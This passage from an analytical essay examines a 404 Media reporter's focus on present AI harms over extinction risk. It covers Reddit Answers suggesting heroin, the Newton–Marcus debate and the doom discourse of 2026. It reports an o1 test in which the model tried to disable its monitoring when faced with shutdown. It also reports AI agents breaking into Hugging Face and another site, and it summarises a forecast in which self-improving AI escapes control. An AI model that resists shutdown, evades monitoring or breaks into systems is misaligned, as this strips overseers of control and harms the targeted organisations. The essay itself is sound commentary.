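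Both Google and Wikipedia could be right. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another study that found Reddit communities became more active after AI Overviews arrived, and Reid said that forums were gaining. Miller fears that fewer visitors "may" mean fewer volunteers and donors. Crawlers and other bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, and the foundation has to pay for the servers that handle this traffic.

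A moderator noticed that Reddit's own AI tool, Reddit Answers, was placing suggestions under discussions in a forum for family doctors. One, on managing pain without opioids, recommended kratom, a herbal extract that American regulators warn people not to use. According to the moderator's account on Slashdot, when they asked about heroin, one answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services, but another pointed to a post by someone who said that heroin had saved their life. A person had written that advice in one conversation, and Reddit's software took it out of context and offered it to people with medical questions.

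Maiberg's 404 Media report, *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*, emphasized that moderators couldn't opt out. Reddit told the site that it had stopped showing these related answers on sensitive topics, a quick fix for a dangerous fault. But Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin for pain relief* noted that moderators still had no way to turn them off. Nobody has reported that anyone took the advice.

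The courts story is the least hostile of the group. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. The share in which a non-prisoner appeared without a lawyer rose from 11% to 16.8% in about five years, Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reported. The line beneath Maiberg's headline, 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, describes wider access to the courts as "potentially good", although the headline itself sounds like a complaint.

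A filing that takes minutes to generate can take a judge hours to read, and the same imbalance makes slop a nuisance. Shah and Levy expect an arms race between these litigants and their opponents' lawyers, and a heavier burden on government agencies, which are frequent defendants. But calling these filings slop would overlook that the person filing may have a real grievance and no money. The Decoder quoted a federal appeals judge, Michael Scudder, on AI's "great promise for enhancing access to justice". It also quoted a legal aid lawyer who said that up to half of New York tenants facing eviction still come to court without a lawyer, despite a law that guarantees them one.

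### What 404 Media has at stake

By January 2024, AI-written versions of articles from Maiberg's own site were competing with the originals, and AI spam was making journalism harder to find on Google. That month the site began requiring an email address to read most articles, so that its founders could reach readers without depending on a search engine or a social network. All four founders signed the explanation, *We Need Your Email Address* (Koebler, 2024).

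404 Media's founders have since made human authorship part of their pitch. The site's June 2026 article *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* carries a notice that human journalists write, report and own the site, for an audience of "real people, not AI scrapers". They know firsthand what slop does to a small publisher, and they also gain subscribers when readers get sick of it.

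### Volume and value

"The majority of the output" is a claim about quantity, so a spammer's ten thousand unread pictures count for more in it than one useful paragraph. It could therefore be true of a technology that does more good than harm. For example, if 600 scientists each saved three and a half hours a week by using AI, they would save 2,100 hours a week in total, but a reporter looking through Facebook wouldn't see that benefit.

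Max Read, a newsletter writer who calls himself an AI skeptic, described benefits of this kind in early 2025. He wrote that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022, and that many people with no stake in the industry were using it for code, research and translation "with no apparent harm done". He conceded that they might be fooling themselves about how much time they saved. But wholesale dismissal of AI annoyed him, and he thought critics did better when they were curious about what they criticized.

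Maiberg's best answer is that AI often benefits some people and burdens others. The scientist saves hours of work, while a librarian has to weed the catalog and a moderator has to delete the medical advice. That is a good reason to report on slop even if AI's total benefits outweigh its harms, but it doesn't justify using the word to sum up the whole technology.

People can also use the word without thinking. Cole said on the December 2024 podcast that being for or against AI had turned into an identity, and she suspected that most people had no strong opinion. Someone who calls any AI-assisted work slop has stopped asking whether it is any good, which is what the word was meant to judge. Maiberg's courts story and his fondness for Glorb's SpongeBob rap are evidence that he doesn't always do this.

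In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer make a left-wing case against skeptics. They agree that there is plenty of hype, but they think that exposing it misses the main dangers. A government that wants to frighten foreign students into silence can use a surveillance tool that makes mistakes, because the mistakes leave everyone afraid. An employer can use a mediocre chatbot to hold down wages. Blix and Glimmer compare this to IKEA and fast fashion, which took over their markets with cheaper and somewhat worse goods.

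This applies less to Maiberg than to critics who say that AI doesn't work. On the same podcast, he praised the idea, from a writer Blix and Glimmer also cite, that AI is a political project for moving authority away from individuals. But the word "slop" encourages readers to laugh at the product, and a laughable product can still replace workers. Doublespeed's influencers were crude fakes, but its founder was selling them as replacements for the people who used to do the work.

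## Why does he put present harms before the risk of catastrophe?

Maiberg was discussing Casey Newton's Platformer column *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* when he said he didn't know whether AI would destroy the world. Newton published it on December 5, 2024, soon after a conference in Berkeley that he described as "long on existential dread". He sorted AI's critics into two camps. Critics outside the industry mostly thought AI "is fake and sucks", while the people who built or studied it mostly thought it was "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second camp.

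To show that AI was real, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the next year. He also kept a file of surprising uses, such as reproducing the lost voice of a patient with ALS. On 404 Media's year-end podcast, Koebler objected that Newton had promised to discuss only generative AI and then listed older machine learning. Koebler was probably right about one item, a bank's scam detection, but not about another, podcasts made from PDFs.

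Newton's main example of a skeptic was Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science who had called AI "wildly overhyped". Marcus liked to publish the silly mistakes of each new model. Newton replied that GPT-4 correctly answered the questions that earlier models had got wrong, and that the skeptics were "staring at the floor" while engineers raised the ceiling. Marcus told him that developers often train models on the exact examples he publishes, and that the models still get slight variations wrong. He also doubted that the growth would last: "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't." Marcus expected powerful AI to arrive eventually, but he thought generative AI was very unlikely to deliver it.

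Newton offered less evidence that AI was dangerous. Amazon's chief security officer had said that hacking attempts against the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, though that figure doesn't show how many of the attempts involved AI. In tests where OpenAI made it appear that its o1 model would be shut down, the model tried to disable its monitoring mechanism 5% of the time. Newton conceded that OpenAI had left the model free to be devious. He worried about both the hacking, which was already causing harm, and the o1 result, which hinted at future trouble.

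The replies were quick and mostly hostile. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called parts of the column "dead-on" but ranked it among Newton's most poorly considered essays. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, thought the technology was real and the hype was manufactured. Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* replaced the two camps with at least nine groups, by Willison's count. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* complained that people often listen to skeptics only once a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore.

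Maiberg never based his case on the claim that AI was fake. Newton has since turned out to be right that the technology is real, and the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 would be enough to show that.

### What Maiberg made of the column

Maiberg said there was nothing "terribly wrong" with Newton's account, which he thought described the far ends of a spectrum. He saw a lot of variety between people who expected AI to disappear as NFTs had and people who thought general intelligence was very close.

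He thought Edward Ongweso Jr. had the best rebuttal because Ongweso challenged the categories themselves, arguing that AI can be both fake and dangerous, like the faulty hiring software in Maiberg's own example. Maiberg added that the opposite combination was also possible.

Ongweso had quoted another writer, Ali Alkhatib, who defines AI as an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy from individuals toward centralized power. Maiberg found this "a pretty useful idea". He said hiring software might do nothing fundamentally different from the automated filters employers already used, but calling it AI shifted power and blame onto the software.

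Alkhatib's definition helps explain why Maiberg cares less than Newton does about how capable the models are becoming, since even a simple program can take a decision away from people. But a more capable program can take over more decisions, and more important ones. If the worry is about who holds authority, the worst case would be a system that no one can overrule, which is roughly what people who fear catastrophe have in mind. Someone who accepts Alkhatib's view therefore has a reason to follow AI's capabilities closely.

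After all this, Maiberg said "I don't know" and explained that he focused on the harms he could see because he thought the site's reporting was "most useful and has the most impact" there. He was choosing what to cover, and was agnostic about whether AI might kill people on a vast scale.

He sounded more dismissive later in the conversation. Newton and Marcus could talk about their big ideas as much as they wanted, he said, but what was actually happening was slop. He was judging which conversation was worth having, and he was talking about the AI of 2024.

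In his 2026 404 Media article *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious*, Maiberg covered an argument by Alexander Lerchner, a senior scientist at DeepMind, that no computational system will ever have experiences. Maiberg wrote that this appeared to conflict with what AI executives say, citing DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, who expects artificial general intelligence to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Philosophers he asked about the paper called the argument sound but said that others had made it "years and years ago", according to 404 Media's summary of the story.

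Lerchner and Hassabis disagree less than Maiberg suggested. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and such a system might do it without being conscious. Chess programs already beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. Lerchner could be right about consciousness and Hassabis right about the economy, and an unconscious system could still be dangerous.

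The headline also suggests more backing from Google than the paper claims. Lerchner states that his findings don't reflect his employer's views, as PPC Land reported. One reader complained online that Maiberg's article never said what Lerchner meant by consciousness, then concluded that the paper doesn't define it either.

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on X that AI could end humanity. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), then backed him up, writing that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

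In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning spread when so many earlier ones from insiders hadn't. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar, who had interviewed Coxon, suggested on the public television station TPT that it was partly because AI systems had recently been hacking other companies and Coxon's former colleagues said they agreed with him.

Hubinger's estimate changed as people repeated it. He had written "I personally think", but Ramkumar paraphrased him as saying "we think", which made one man's guess sound like a group's view. *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) first gave the figure correctly but then described Anthropic employees as suggesting that AI "is going to kill us all within 10 years", although a chance of a little over 10% means that people will probably survive the decade.

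404 Media's founders published their staff column *Behind the Blog: How to Talk About AI Doom* on September 11. Maiberg shares the byline with the other three, but each founder writes separately in these columns, so we can't infer his opinion from the title. His "I don't know" was 21 months old by then, and he may have changed his mind.

Koebler's essay, published four days later, comes closer to an answer, but it gives his own view, not Maiberg's. He set aside the question of extinction and wrote that AI agents, programs that can act on the internet on their own, were certain to be "annoying as hell". One agent, Kudzu, had emailed the site to dispute an article. It explained that its owner had told it to earn money and that it had earned nothing after spending $147.17 on computing. Koebler also called it "indisputable" that the new models could do more, whatever anyone thought of the doom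 talk.

His title is a good joke, but it compares only how likely the harms are, not how bad they would be. If a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is anywhere near the right estimate, it matters more than the certainty of irritating email.

WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, from the public radio program *On the Media*, divided the subject much as Maiberg would. Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* discussed the rival narratives that exaggerate and minimize AI's power. Koebler then discussed marketers who fill Reddit with posts to influence chatbots.

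### What a reporter can check

The best reason for Maiberg to put present harms first is that he can check whether they are real. He can read the leaked document, test the image generator, or call the person whose face is in the picture. He can't check Hubinger's 10% estimate this way. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, and two well-informed people could give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 without either being able to prove the other wrong.

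Present harms also have victims who need help now, such as women whose classmates make fake nudes of them. A story about these harms can lead a company to change its policy within weeks, while the benefit of a story about extinction is much harder to see.

Other critics go further and say that talk of doom serves the companies, an argument Maiberg didn't make in the December 2024 conversation. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described a billionaire campaign to profit from panic, and noted that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or at most a few months. Talk of doom could attract investors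 by making the companies' products sound extraordinarily powerful.

*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls doomers and boosters two sides of the same coin because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. That describes the two groups fairly well, but it doesn't show that their shared belief is false.

The marketing theory also does not easily explain why researchers resign, since resigning is an odd way to promote a former employer. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, declined to judge whether the predictions were true but took the researchers' fear as sincere. He thought that they were bad at expressing it, and that Hubinger had mentioned human extinction as if sharing a fun fact.

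Whether people are sincere doesn't settle whether they are right. The subtitle of *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* (Sumner, 2026) allows that AI's leaders may be "lying liars" whose products could still cause a worldwide disaster. This is close to the argument that Maiberg admired in Ongweso. If a faulty product can be dangerous, so can one whose chief executive exaggerates what it can do.

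### Harms that nobody can undo

Little published criticism names Maiberg. Newton's column doesn't mention him or 404 Media, and Koebler said that neither Newton nor the people who answered him had really addressed how the site covers AI. The objections to Maiberg's priorities therefore come from arguments with other people.

The most serious objection is about timing. Waiting for verified harm makes sense when someone can repair the damage or at least stop it from happening again. Civitai could still delete its models of real people, even though it acted late. Nobody could correct an extinction afterward, so a rule of acting only on harms that have already happened would never lead anyone to act on that risk.

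The objection doesn't depend on Hubinger's number. If he is wrong by a factor of a hundred and the true chance is one in a thousand, then with about eight billion people alive, the average loss is still eight million lives, roughly the population of New York City. The weakness of this calculation is that anyone can make up a small probability, multiply it by eight billion and demand attention. The probability therefore needs some support, and the people who fear catastrophe offer an account of how it would happen.

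The account starts with AI that can do the work of a researcher at an AI company. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 on the current path. It could then help to build a better system, and each system could build a better one until people could no longer keep up with or control the result. In the group's most lurid scenario, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed before it triggers them. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, responded to the forecast by estimating a "maybe 20%" chance that AI systems acting against people's intentions would disrupt ordinary life within a year, counting wars and other collateral damage as well as death. Wennerberg quotes both forecasts, which are easier to check than most predictions of catastrophe because they give dates.

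Marcus's doubts matter more to the risk of catastrophe than to a story about fake nudes. If generative AI can't lead to a system that improves itself, this kind of catastrophe is further off, and reporters can reasonably spend their time on other things. But Marcus made that argument in 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since.

Another objection is that people can worry about both present harms and catastrophe. A government can do this more easily than a newsroom with four founders, which would lose a month of reporting on Civitai if it spent that month on forecasts. Newton and Marcus, for all their differences, both wanted a dedicated AI regulator, and one agency could deal with deepfakes as well as dangerous models. Lennard may be right that executives would rather discuss the apocalypse than their data centers, but that is a reason to question them about both.

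The two sets of critics don't mix much. Wennerberg went to a book talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing technology critic who has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline". The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people protesting against extinction and people protesting against data centers had so little to do with each other.

### When the agents broke in

Present harms and what skeptics call speculative risks became harder to separate in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a German website, and Koebler said the break-ins were one cause of the talk of doom that September.

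The break-ins are present harms, since they have already happened to known targets. Maiberg had already investigated one of those targets, Hugging Face, for hosting models that people used to make sexual images. But the break-ins are also a small example of what safety researchers had warned could happen when a system goes past its limits to reach a goal it was given. In 2024, Newton's best example of such behavior came from a test that OpenAI had set up to provoke it.

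O'Neil (2026) drew a different lesson in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*. She says doomsday stories begin with obedient, reliable agents to which people gradually hand over their money, power grids and weapons. Real agents, in her account, make mistakes all the time and keep breaking into things as a way to reach their goals. She thinks the danger is that they will take down the internet, and modern life with it. That would also be a catastrophe, and a much nearer one. Her argument also assumes that people won't hand important systems to unreliable software, but the employers in Maiberg's hiring example do exactly that.

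The break-ins fit well with Maiberg's statement that the site looks at what the technology "actually does". They don't fit his other description of his work, that he focuses on "what people are actually doing", because the intruder at Hugging Face was what Koebler called a "rogue agent swarm". Human extinction is still a forecast that no reporter can confirm in advance, but reporters can find out how an agent got into a company's network, who was supposed to be watching it and what the developer knew. They can use the same kinds of leaked documents and inside sources that Maiberg used to report on Amazon and Microsoft.
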